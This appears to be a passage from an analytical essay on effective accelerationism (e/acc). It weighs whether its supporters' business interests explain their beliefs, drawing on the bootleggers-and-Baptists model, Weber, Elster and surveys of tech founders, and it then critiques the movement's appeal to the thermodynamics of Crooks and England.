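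These people were not protecting a fund, and most used false names, so they could not advertise themselves. But they did benefit, since it is pleasant to hear that one's work is heroic. Asparouhova sympathises with the movement and relies largely on what its founders said about its members. She mentions an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. If the result is reliable, it counts against the view that e/acc was just a new label for one party's economics. But she does not say how many people responded, and presumably anyone who saw the poll could have voted.

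In *E/acc rising*, the critic Michelle Santiago Cortés looked at the profiles of people who used the label. Some belonged to well-connected figures in Silicon Valley, but many more belonged to ordinary users who, she suspected, hoped to associate themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan. One Twitter user had called such labels "pronouns for tech people". Santiago Cortés quotes the design and media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who on a podcast compared them to naming one's university in a profile and said they also supply a common enemy. Status is a different interest from profit, but people can enjoy the company a belief puts them in and still hold it, as members of churches and political parties often do.

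Giulio Prisco, who writes the newsletter Turing Church, is a clearer case. He became an extropian in the 1990s, long before Extropic or e/acc existed, and has called himself one ever since. He recognised the same spirit in e/acc when he read about it in December 2023. He agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and that minds will eventually have to move to new physical forms. But he disagreed on points that a mere fan might have accepted. He thought explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's, and he wanted humans to settle the solar system first. He looked for reasons not to call himself an effective accelerationist and found none, but wrote only that "perhaps" he would.

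Prisco shows that a person can accept the strangest parts of the doctrine with no obvious commercial reason, and that such people existed before the movement did, but one enthusiast can't show how common they are. Verdon told Hsu that he often receives private messages from people who were depressed about AI and feel that e/acc saved them. But the people who write to thank him are the ones it helped, and his example was someone who started a company instead of joining an AI safety laboratory.

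No good survey or ethnography of e/acc's members seems to exist. A useful one would ask a random sample of a defined group, such as the owners of every account that displayed the label on a certain date, about their jobs, their shareholdings and what they believed before 2022. It should also ask which parts of the doctrine they accept. Someone who uses "e/acc" to mean that technology has generally been good for people is probably sincere, but their sincerity isn't evidence that anyone believes in the technocapital singularity.

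The label's later history suggests that the modest version was the common one. Interviewed by McCarty Carino (2025) for *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*, Asparouhova described e/acc as an umbrella term for several subcultures rather than a coherent ideology. She thought use of the label had probably peaked in 2024 because confidence had spread throughout the industry. That confidence would have left people who mainly wanted to feel proud of their work with no further need for the label, but it would have given those who had adopted a cosmology little reason to drop it.

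### Bootleggers and Baptists

Supporters of e/acc also accuse their opponents of marketing for business interests. They borrow the argument from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a short 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, an American economist who had worked for federal regulators. Yandle had been puzzled that agencies kept choosing expensive, clumsy rules when cheaper ones were available. He stopped assuming that regulators were making mistakes and began to ask who wanted such rules.

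Yandle's example was the laws in parts of the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when bars and shops closed for the day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists' public moral argument gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly support the same politicians. Yandle thought rules with both kinds of support were especially likely to pass and to last.

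The bootleggers matter most in the details of a rule. A Baptist might be just as happy with a high tax on alcohol or a campaign against drunkenness, but a bootlegger wants a rule that shuts down his legal competitors without reducing demand. In the late 1970s, for example, American regulators made new coal-fired power stations install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states wanted power stations to keep buying their high-sulphur coal.

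Andreessen applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would make more money if the government licensed a few approved suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source software. He also suspected that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups paid them to worry about AI. In his view the bootleggers usually win because, unlike the idealists, they understand how to shape a law. He pointed to the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which were supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left the largest banks even larger.

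Andreessen left himself out of the analysis, although, as Paris Marx observed, venture capitalists also have an interest in the outcome. The model applies equally to campaigns against a rule and campaigns for one. In a campaign against regulation, Verdon and Prisco would be the Baptists, who oppose it on principle, and investors would be the bootleggers, who profit when it is defeated.

Verdon was making a similar charge by 2023, when he told Fridman that fear of AI might be a tool for large companies seeking regulatory capture. By 2026 he was directing it at Anthropic. He told Hsu that effective altruism and fear of AI had "given birth to" the company, and that it was obsessed with building a singleton, one AI powerful enough to dominate all others. Hsu said that most people who fear AI are altruists. Verdon agreed about most of them, but said the problem was more likely to be their bosses,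 or their bosses' bosses. He compared such people to parasites that use the body's immune system for their own ends. He said a self-interested person can exploit altruists by founding a safety laboratory, letting them build the most powerful AI in the world, and then pushing them aside.

Verdon did not accuse Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of doing this. He said Amodei was a good person who trusts people too readily, and that somebody worse could therefore take over the company and its models. His argument is about concentrated power, and it would be just as strong if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

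His account of the company's motives is harder to follow. He once said that the heads of AI laboratories saw a very profitable product and used a "cult" of people worried about AI to recruit clever staff, which would make them bootleggers. But he also said that Anthropic was building something the market did not want, and that perhaps its aim was not a great product but central control of AI to keep the future safe. If that is true, Anthropic's leaders are well-funded Baptists, and their safety talk is not a cover for profit. The recruitment charge also resembles one that critics bring against e/acc, whose label, as Breland noted, helps people find jobs and investors.

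### The interests behind AI safety

Some of the interests that Andreessen and Verdon describe are on the public record. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed in its announcement of the grant that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds a great deal of safety research, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

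Some of the people who fund warnings about AI have owned part of Anthropic, which builds it. They could profit from a rule that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. A strict rule could also cost them a lot, because Anthropic is trying to build very capable systems. Their holdings create a conflict of interest, but don't show which policy they would profit from.

The AI companies' record is also mixed. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models, which fits Andreessen's theory. Asparouhova thought the laboratories' caution might be partly strategic, and noted that their leaders had watched social media executives suffer for ignoring politicians. But in June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, the supposed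 bootlegger, sided with e/acc in opposing a California safety bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold that would have spared almost every start-up. OpenAI seems to have liked regulation in general more than it liked particular rules.

Safety advocates reply first that their worries are older than the companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, according to The New Atlantis. That was ten years before OpenAI existed, so nobody could have been defending its market share. The same reasoning supports Prisco's sincerity, since he held his views long before anyone could profit from e/acc.

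They also point to proposals that would have hurt the market leader. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, so a pause would have set OpenAI back the most. A sceptic can answer that a pause would have helped anyone who was behind, and that Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. But most of the more than one thousand initial signatories had no such company.

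The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in May 2023. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that big technology companies were promoting fears of extinction for their own benefit, Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Verdon also left Google and cites his departure as a sign of conviction. Self-interest is a less likely motive in Hinton's case, because he did not leave to start a company that would profit if people agreed with him. But he was 75 and said it was time to retire, so he was probably giving up less than Verdon.

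### What motive can settle

Andreessen's remark about paid experts proves too much, because the same reasoning would require him to discount his own essay. If a think tank salary is a reason to discount someone's fear of AI, then a share in a venture fund's profits is a reason to discount someone's enthusiasm for it. Molly White is more consistent, since her charge in Citation Needed applies to effective altruism as well as to e/acc.

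She applies the charge consistently, but a charge that applies both to people who want to slow AI down and to people who want to speed it up cannot help anyone choose between them. It is also too easy to make, because almost everyone who knows enough about AI to have a detailed opinion earns money from building it, investing in it, studying it or writing about it. If profiting from a belief showed that someone did not hold it, almost nobody in the debate would count as sincere. So the fact that e/acc's adherents profit from it does not show that they are pretending. A critic can still make a narrower charge by showing that a particular investor adopted e/acc at a convenient moment, or dropped one of its principles when following it became expensive.

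Even a proven motive would not settle whether the doctrine is true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments. Similarly, whether regulators know enough to steer a new technology does not depend on who raises the doubt. Andreessen recognised this in his attack on the bootleggers. After describing their motives, he said that was not enough and went on to discuss their arguments.

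Motive matters when readers have to take someone's word, because their evidence then includes the speaker's honesty, which is less reliable when the speaker has an interest in the claim. Verdon told Hsu that it would be hard to beat the impact of getting 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt of power, which he hopes Extropic's technology will deliver. Until outsiders have measured the chips, his stake in the company is a good reason for caution. The same goes for an AI company that describes the dangers or safety of a model nobody else can examine.

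A writer's financial interest is also a reason to look for what the writer has left out. The 2% figure that Andreessen takes from Nordhaus comes from a published estimate that anyone can check, but it covers only how the gains from innovation are divided, not who bears the harm when a technology goes wrong. A reader who knows that Andreessen invests in technology may notice this omission sooner, but the omission would weaken his argument just as much if he had no investments.

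## The view that belief and interest work together

A person can believe a doctrine, exaggerate it to win an audience and profit when it spreads, and Verdon comes close to describing himself this way. During the 2026 interview with Hsu, the documentary maker John Greer asked Verdon about his pseudonym. Verdon said that Twitter's algorithm used to reward strong reactions of any kind, which pushed opinion on every question towards two extremes. Fear of AI was already one extreme, so he decided to take the opposite one, whatever his own position between safety and unlimited acceleration. He did this through an "instrumental character" whose manner he did not want people to confuse with his own.

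He denied that the character was kayfabe or role-play, and he defended its style by its results. He could publish a hundred short posts in a day, and they drew far more views than one careful post that took much longer to write. He thought he was in "a memetic war for real estate in people's minds", meaning a competition over which ideas spread. He argued that policy drifts towards common opinions, so anyone who changes those opinions will eventually change policy. He believed this had already worked for AI.

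Verdon described his method much as a public relations consultant might describe a campaign, but he also defended at length the ideas he was promoting in the same interview. His method makes the Jezos account a poor guide to his opinions. The slogan "accelerate or die", which he also used that day, doesn't convey the views he explained to Greer. He said that he had once wanted no central control at all but now thought a balance was important. His model was the Federal Reserve, which makes one large choice and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI, but he disliked every current proposal and wanted no regulation for now.

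### Why a believer in hyperstition would advertise

Verdon bases his version of hyperstition on Friston's theory of active inference, which holds that a brain constantly predicts what will happen. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise its picture of the world or act to make the world fit the picture. Verdon stresses action, saying that people steer towards the futures they imagine, as a car goes where its driver is looking. He gives Extropic as an example. He says he had to be a "slightly insane" optimist to try to reinvent how computers use transistors, and he thinks the technology might otherwise have arrived 20 years later.

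Anyone who accepts hyperstition has a reason to advertise. If people build what they expect to see, then spreading optimism produces growth, and if growth is good, a believer who kept quiet would be neglecting a duty. Most factual claims don't work this way. Publicity doesn't change the boiling point of water, so we might reasonably wonder why someone was putting so much effort into publicising it. But we can learn very little about motives from heavy promotion of hyperstition, since a sincere believer and a hired publicist would both do it.

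Hyperstition resembles what founders do when they raise money. They ask investors and engineers to act as if a product will exist, and the resulting money and work help create it. But confidence can only help where human effort makes the difference, so it might get a chip built but won't change how much energy the chip uses. Hyperstition also gives believers a reason to say encouraging things they haven't checked.

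Verdon applies the idea unevenly. He says people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely. But he also warns that a stagnant civilisation might persuade itself that asteroids are not worth thinking about, and then be wiped out by one. That warning assumes thinking about a disaster can help prevent it.

### Elective affinity

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote of an "elective affinity" between ideas and interests, which attract and strengthen each other without either being the other's sole cause. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), he discussed Calvinists who believed that God had already decided whom to save. They could not change the decision, but they looked anxiously for signs of it, and many came to treat steady success at work as one. Their religion also disapproved of luxury, so they tended to put their profits back into their businesses. Although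 they had not become Calvinists to get rich, a merchant would have found it easier to keep a religion that approved of his daily habits than one that condemned them.

E/acc may appeal to founders in a similar way. A founder works long hours to make a company grow. In the Notes he reads that growth is the direction of the universe and that money goes to companies useful to civilisation, so his profits start to look like evidence that he is doing good. Verdon himself said in 2026 that accelerationists build useful things and the world rewards them with capital and status. A founder who accepts this will probably find the doctrine more convincing as he gets richer.

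An affinity between ideas and interests allows for exceptions. Buterin had a large stake in technology but rejected the idea that profit alone indicates the right direction, while Prisco accepted most of the cosmology with no obvious stake. The weakness of this explanation is that a fit is easy to find afterwards, because almost any doctrine suits somebody. We also need to know how the interest could have affected what people believe.

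### Coming to believe what it pays to say

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for thinking that leans towards a conclusion the thinker wants. People want to feel reasonable, so they rarely believe whatever they like. They search harder for faults in unwelcome evidence, and stop looking for evidence once they have enough to support the answer they prefer. An investor might accept the Notes' argument against regulators after one reading, then spend a week looking for mistakes in a study that favours safety rules, and feel that he had been careful both times.

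The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A deliberate liar has to keep the truth separate from his story and hide his nervousness, and the strain may give him away. Someone who believes his own story avoids this strain. If he turns out to be wrong, other people will probably forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. He may never have known the truth, because he can avoid learning it by choosing what to read and remember.

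Critics of the theory point out that people in laboratory experiments detect lies only slightly better than chance, so liars would have little need to deceive themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most of these experiments involve strangers telling trivial lies to people who cannot question them. An investor raising a fund runs a greater risk of being caught in a lie, because he faces repeated questions from people he will meet again.

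There is better evidence that arguing for a position changes what people believe. The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. In 2022 they reported that debaters' private beliefs moved towards their assigned side before the debate began. An investor who started praising e/acc because it was useful could therefore end up believing it. The adoption claim would then be true of him even though his belief is now sincere.

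Verdon has a similar theory about his opponents. He told Greer that people reject evidence that would force their brains to change too much, then invent reasons for doing so. He used this to explain why people in Berkeley resist e/acc and why engineers doubt his chips. He applied it to himself only briefly, adding "Obviously, I'm biased here" after predicting that computers based on physics would drive the next investment boom.

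### How investors spread other people's ideas

Investors can also shape a movement without lying, paying anyone, or changing anyone's mind, including their own. If many people are posting ideas about technology for their own reasons, investors with large audiences can repeat the ideas they like and ignore the rest. The public then mostly sees the ideas that investors like. The writers whose ideas are repeated gain followers and write more, and newcomers imitate them.

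Much of e/acc's history fits this description. It began as a joke among a few pseudonymous users but soon reached people with much larger audiences. Verdon lists the investors Balaji Srinivasan, Andreessen and Tan among those who adopted it. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, devoted a podcast episode, *Ep 76*, to Verdon. He introduced e/acc as an idea "going viral among tech's elite" and its founder as a pioneer, and he helped spread the idea by presenting Verdon to his own audience.

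Investors also chose which parts of the doctrine to promote. Andreessen kept the founders' case for markets, which suited him, but left out the part that would have caused trouble, their indifference to whether intelligence stays human. This is probably the best evidence of selective amplification.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suspects that e/acc's opponents do much to amplify it. In a 2026 post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she wondered whether the movement barely exists. The three or so adherents she had spoken to each held unorthodox views. Across the movement, she saw both a hope that a vastly powerful AI will destroy humanity because it is better than us, and a belief that AI will be too ordinary or slow to be dangerous. She suggested that e/acc is well known because it upsets people who worry about AI, who then keep it in mind as an enemy, and because trolls enjoy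 playing the villain. Journalists also need someone to interview on the other side. She thought the more typical opponent is an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk but has not got round to thinking about it, and who would be much less interesting to interview than Beff Jezos.

A reader replied on her blog that most of e/acc's promoters were cranks, hucksters or fools, and that venture capitalists had used them as "cats paws". The reader also recalled a "Cambrian explosion" of earlier online ideologies with names ending in "/acc", each with about ten people posting. If that is right, investors had many ideologies to choose from, and e/acc may have succeeded more because they chose it than because of its arguments.

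Grace's post also drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, under the title *What is up with e/acc*. One commenter compared the support for fast AI development to an alliance with several "on ramps", which people can join for incompatible reasons without weakening it, as long as they back the same policy. Another wrote that Jezos's camp overstates its beliefs because "accelerate at all costs" makes a better meme, which is close to what Verdon told Greer. Several others thought e/acc had been a short-lived meme, and one pointed out that large meet-ups in London had stopped. An adherent answered that many people on X share its values without using the label.

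These are impressions, mostly from people who dislike the movement, but two of them fit together. One commenter said that e/acc gives its supporters nothing to do, apart from posting, that other people in technology are not already doing. Another said that if making the most profit from technology is the same as accelerating it as much as possible, then a16z does for e/acc what Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) does for effective altruism. A committed effective altruist can be recognised by the money he gives away, whereas a committed effective accelerationist might go to work at a start-up, as he would have done anyway.

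The simplest explanation is that supporters think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, which gives them good reason to want AI's benefits sooner even if they have no business interest in it. That may describe many supporters, but their jobs could still have affected how they judged the risk.

### Elster's objection

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticised Marxists for explaining beliefs by the benefits they bring to a class. By the same reasoning, the fact that investors benefit from e/acc does not show that anyone believes it for that reason. Elster argued that such an explanation needs a feedback mechanism, in which the benefit a belief produces helps to maintain or spread it. Natural selection provides this feedback in biology, but Elster wanted anyone offering such an explanation of social life to identify the mechanism.

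The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this demand for a mechanism was too strict. He argued that long before Darwin described how it could come about, naturalists had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. But naturalists could compare thousands of species, and critics of e/acc have only one movement, a few years old, so they need to identify the mechanism.

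Attention is the easiest mechanism to trace. Verdon saw that extreme posts got more views, so he wrote more of them. But extreme opinions attract attention whether or not they suit business, and this presumably helped e/acc's opponents as well. Investors are more selective in what they amplify, and evidence that writers changed what they posted after investors began sharing their posts would satisfy Elster.

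Fundraising may provide another loop. Venture capitalists have to persuade institutions to give them money to invest, and The New York Review of Books (2024) describes how this became much harder in 2023. American venture funds raised $128.3 billion in 2021 and $173 billion in 2022, but the total dropped by 60% in 2023. In a bad year, a manager who is sincerely confident about technology may raise a fund when one who has doubts cannot. The doubters would gradually leave, and the profession would fill with sincere optimists who had not chosen their beliefs for money.

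Jezos and bayeslord wrote the Notes in 2022, a record year for fundraising, so a shortage of money does not explain them. It could explain Andreessen's manifesto, which he published during the slump that followed. To show that the loop exists, a researcher would have to compare what managers said about technology with how much they later raised.

### Whether founders disliked regulation before they were rich

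If founders opposed regulation only after they had something to lose, that would suggest their interests came first. The best evidence on this comes from a survey taken in February 2017, five years before e/acc existed. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses, a rate of 16%, and analysed those from US citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

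Most of the founders supported redistribution, so they were not libertarians. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton for president in 2016, 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% favoured raising taxes on incomes above $250,000. But 82% also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Asked to choose among four combinations of policies, 60% of founders chose taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes while not tightly regulating business, compared with at most about 36% of any donor or public group.

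The founders supported taxes that they would have to pay, which suggests that they don't simply favour whatever makes them richer. They might still have opposed regulation in order to protect their companies, so Broockman and colleagues ran experiments to test this.

The researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists were unfair. The founders have no obvious stake in the price of flowers, so their answers suggest a general belief in market prices.

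Another experiment varied the wording of the statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. When the statement mentioned the technology industry instead of business in general, founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Democratic donors' agreement rose by 0.46, so the founders' increase may not reflect self-interest. Founders agreed less when the statement was about banks, and the gap between their answers on technology and on banks was 0.78 points, the same as for the donors. The gap for ordinary Democrats was 0.39. Founders therefore favored their own industry over banking, but no more than wealthy Democrats in other lines of work did.

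Broockman and colleagues also surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. They surveyed 158 computer science students and 150 biology students, according to PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians*. The founders' favourite combination of high taxes and light regulation appealed to 57% of the computer science students but only 39% of the biology students. The computer science students also agreed with the founders about Uber and florists, but they sided with other Democrats on unions.

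Some of the founders' outlook therefore seems to predate their wealth, while their hostility to unions may come from being employers. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causes, and that students may already be thinking of their future interests. The students were also different people from the founders, so the study did not track how anyone's opinions formed or whether they lasted after success.

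Nobody seems to have repeated the founder survey, but two later studies complicate it. One of them, *Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025), compared technology workers in different countries. It found that workers abroad tend to share the cultural liberalism of American workers, but not their economic preferences. This suggests that a dislike of regulation is not simply part of an engineer's temperament, though employees may differ from founders.

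The other study supports the view that experience, more than temperament, shapes business owners' politics. In *The Politics of Small Business Owners*, Malhotra, Margalit and Shi (2025) surveyed 701 people who had received pandemic loans for small businesses and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned one. Owners leaned further to the right, especially those with employees, who have more rules to deal with. Willingness to take risks, individualism and belief in hard work could not explain both who became an owner and how owners voted. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that running a business makes people more conservative about regulation, though they do not claim to have proved causation. Fewer than one in 200 of the people they invited took part.

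If both temperament and experience matter, they could form the kind of loop Elster wanted. Someone who already likes markets reads e/acc posts and starts a company, as one of Verdon's correspondents did. Running it brings him into contact with regulators, which makes him like markets even more. His business interest and his belief have grown together without any dishonesty on his part.

The survey also helps explain why e/acc found an audience so quickly, because it shows that founders opposed regulation before Jezos wrote about it. Malhotra wrote in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) that the researchers had wanted to predict whether technology's elite would push their views inside the Democratic Party or leave it. Wealthy donors have since moved to the right, according to Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*, although employees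 of Meta, Alphabet and Apple still overwhelmingly backed Democrats in 2024.

### How much profit reveals about belief

It is hard to tell whether an investor sincerely believes in e/acc by looking at whether he profits from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere believer has an 80% chance of profiting, because believers tend to invest in technology, and that a cynic has a 95% chance. Profit is then about 1.2 times as likely if the investor is a cynic (0.95 ÷ 0.8). If we began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, learning that he profited should raise the chance that he is a cynic only from 50% to about 54%.

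Suppose he does something that follows from the doctrine but costs him money, such as opposing a rule that would have protected his own company from competitors, and suppose the probability of this is 0.3 for a believer and 0.05 for a cynic. The act is six times as likely if he believes, so from the same starting point the chance that he is sincere rises to about 86%. If we also know that he has profited from e/acc, the chance falls only to about 83%.

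The absence of a sacrifice is much weaker evidence. Under these assumptions, 70% of believers and 95% of cynics would not make one, so its absence raises the chance that he is a cynic only to about 58%. The result also depends on how often cynics make sacrifices for show. If 15% did, a sacrifice would be only twice as likely to come from a believer as from a cynic.

Self-deception can also make a believer hard to tell from a cynic. An investor who has talked himself into e/acc because it suits him may find a seemingly honest reason to avoid each sacrifice, and his record would then look much like a cynic's.

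## Whether the physics supports deregulation

Because profiting from a view is such weak evidence of whether someone believes it, this section considers whether e/acc's own argument works. If thermodynamics implied that governments should leave AI alone, that would explain why a physicist like Verdon opposes regulation, without any appeal to business interests. Otherwise, supporters may have reached their conclusion in some other way and added the physics afterward.

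In the Notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord leave several links in their reasoning unstated. With those links filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter under a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture free energy and disperse it as heat.
2. Futures that contain more of this matter are therefore exponentially more probable.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are all examples of this process.
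4. So is capitalism, which directs resources to the companies that are most useful to civilisation.
5. A population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness.
6. Regulation from above reduces those differences, and regulators know too little to make up for the loss.
7. We ought to help civilisation grow and capture more energy.
8. We therefore ought not to over-regulate new technologies.

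Only the claims about matter and probable futures are physics. The claim about fitness comes from population genetics, and the claims about capitalism and regulators belong to economics. The claim that we ought to help is a moral judgement, which the Notes express as following the "will of the universe". Verdon put it more plainly on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he described how thermodynamic adaptation produced us, said "that process is good and we should keep it going", and called this the core thesis.

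### What Crooks and England proved

The physics starts from a theorem about running a process backwards. Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, gives the example of a gas in a cylinder whose walls stay at a constant temperature. A piston compresses the gas at a steady speed. The molecules move differently each time, so the amount of entropy (roughly, disorder) that this produces also varies. In the reverse process, the piston starts from where it stopped and moves back out at the same speed. Crooks proved that

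F(ω) ÷ R(−ω) = e^ω

Here ω is an amount of entropy, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, and e is about 2.718. F(ω) is the probability that the forward process produces that amount of entropy, and R(−ω) is the probability that the reverse process reduces entropy by the same amount. If ω is 10, the first probability is about 22,000 times the second. For anything large enough to see, ω is so large that the reduction never happens, which is why a billiard table never returns the energy that the balls lost to friction.

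The theorem is well established and, unlike most results in the field, holds even for systems far from equilibrium. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026), a review of the subject, describes it as a detailed version of a relation that the physicist Christopher Jarzynski had found shortly before. (The Notes call it a "fluctuation dissipation theorem", which is the name of an older result about systems close to equilibrium.) But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not two different futures such as one with many data centres and one with few, so it cannot by itself show that the future that uses more energy is more probable.

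Jeremy England used the same kind of reasoning to study living things. A bacterium in a dish of nutrients often becomes two bacteria, but nobody has ever seen one of the two turn back into the food that made it. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, worked out how much heat this one-sidedness costs. In its simplest form, his result is

Δs ≥ ln(g ÷ δ)

Δs is the total entropy produced when a replicator makes one copy of itself, counting both the heat it releases and the change in its internal order. The growth rate g is how often each replicator copies itself, δ is how often one falls apart into the exact ingredients it came from, and ln is the natural logarithm. A replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart in this way must therefore produce more entropy.

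In a 2012 preprint of the paper, England applied this to an RNA molecule that copies itself about once an hour and lasts about four years. Four years is about 35,000 hours, and ln(35,000) is about 10.5, which he converted into a minimum of 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10, so the molecule works close to the limit. DNA lasts millions of years, and copying it at the same speed would require at least 16 kilocalories, more than the reaction can supply. He also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times its minimum heat, but the published version raised the estimate to about six times.

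England's result sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must produce to copy itself. It does not imply that a replicator which produces more heat will spread. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived England's relation by another route and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. But he summarised its consequence cautiously, writing that a replicator which dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster".

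Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the underlying theory but argues that England misapplied it. A replicator speeds up the making of copies, and anything that speeds up a reaction also speeds up its reverse. Existing copies would therefore help new ones turn back into raw ingredients, so each replicator's chance of reverting would rise as the population grew, rather than staying fixed as δ requires. Real replicators mostly break down into waste instead, and thermodynamics sets no general link between how fast they do that and how fast they copy. Using the actual death rate of *E. coli* in the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy for a bacterium to divide, but a dividing bacterium produces about 330 billion. The minimum is so far below the real figure that it is almost useless for predicting which bacteria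 will succeed.

### From one replicator to the whole universe

England and his colleagues later compared different futures in a paper called *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, which presents the idea of dissipative adaptation. The essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, which examines e/acc's use of this work on the forum LessWrong, explains that the comparison requires a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and is driven by something outside it, as sunlight drives the Earth. The universe as a whole has no surroundings, so the theory does not apply to it.

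Even where the theory applies, the relative probability of two outcomes depends partly on how much work the system absorbed and dissipated on the way to each, and partly on how easily each could turn back into the starting state. The outcome that dissipates most is therefore not necessarily the most likely. A mathematics student who commented on the essay pointed out that the ease of reversal can easily outweigh the dissipation, and that nobody can estimate it except in the simplest models. Physicists can't calculate it even for a puddle of water, so they can't tell whether physics favours an economy with more AI.

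England himself wrote in a 2015 article, which the student quoted, that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". He added that the most likely result of driving a system hard is sometimes a pile of broken shards. He has also objected to grand conclusions drawn from his research. Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin* featured a physicist named Jeremy England whose theory seems to make God unnecessary. England (2017) replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that Brown had misinterpreted his research. According to *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life* in the *Jewish Review of Books*, England is an observant Jew and objected to how the novel presented his work's implications for religion. He was not discussing e/acc, but its founders also took a philosophy of life from his equations.

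Other physicists have questioned parts of the theory. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some see no need for the "generalised second law" England proposed, because ordinary thermodynamics can already account for entropy that flows in and out of a system. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) looks at models of molecular motors, daily biological rhythms and how cells adjust to signals. Living things need some dissipation, but in some of these models more would upset the balance the cell depends on, and real systems seem to operate at intermediate levels.

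Verdon told Fridman that living things are far better at producing heat than a rock of the same mass, and that the universe "wants to produce more entropy". This argument has a further problem at the scale that interests him most, because black holes hold vastly more entropy than anything life could make. The LessWrong essayist imagined a civilisation that uses all the energy of a galaxy and stops two black holes from merging to protect an inhabited planet. Stopping the merger would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in three trillion years, so if its goal were more entropy, it should let the planet die.

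### From what is likely to what is right

Even if the physics were correct and growing civilisations were more probable, it would not follow that we ought to promote growth. The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. A reader made the same complaint in a comment under the Notes. He imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed younger living things.

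Jezos has answered this objection on Twitter. He argued that our values come from our culture, that cultures compete, and that those that survive will have values that help their members grow. What people think is right will therefore drift towards what thermodynamics makes likely. He admitted that he was deliberately misusing the word "ought", and the argument depends on that misuse. It may predict which values will be common in a thousand years, but an empire that exterminated its neighbours would also spread its values, and that would not make them right.

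Verdon could drop the derivation from physics and say that he values growth, as he did when he called the process good. Many people would agree with him, at least about the growth of knowledge and prosperity. But he would then have to defend growth against other things people value, and he could no longer appeal to physics to settle the matter.

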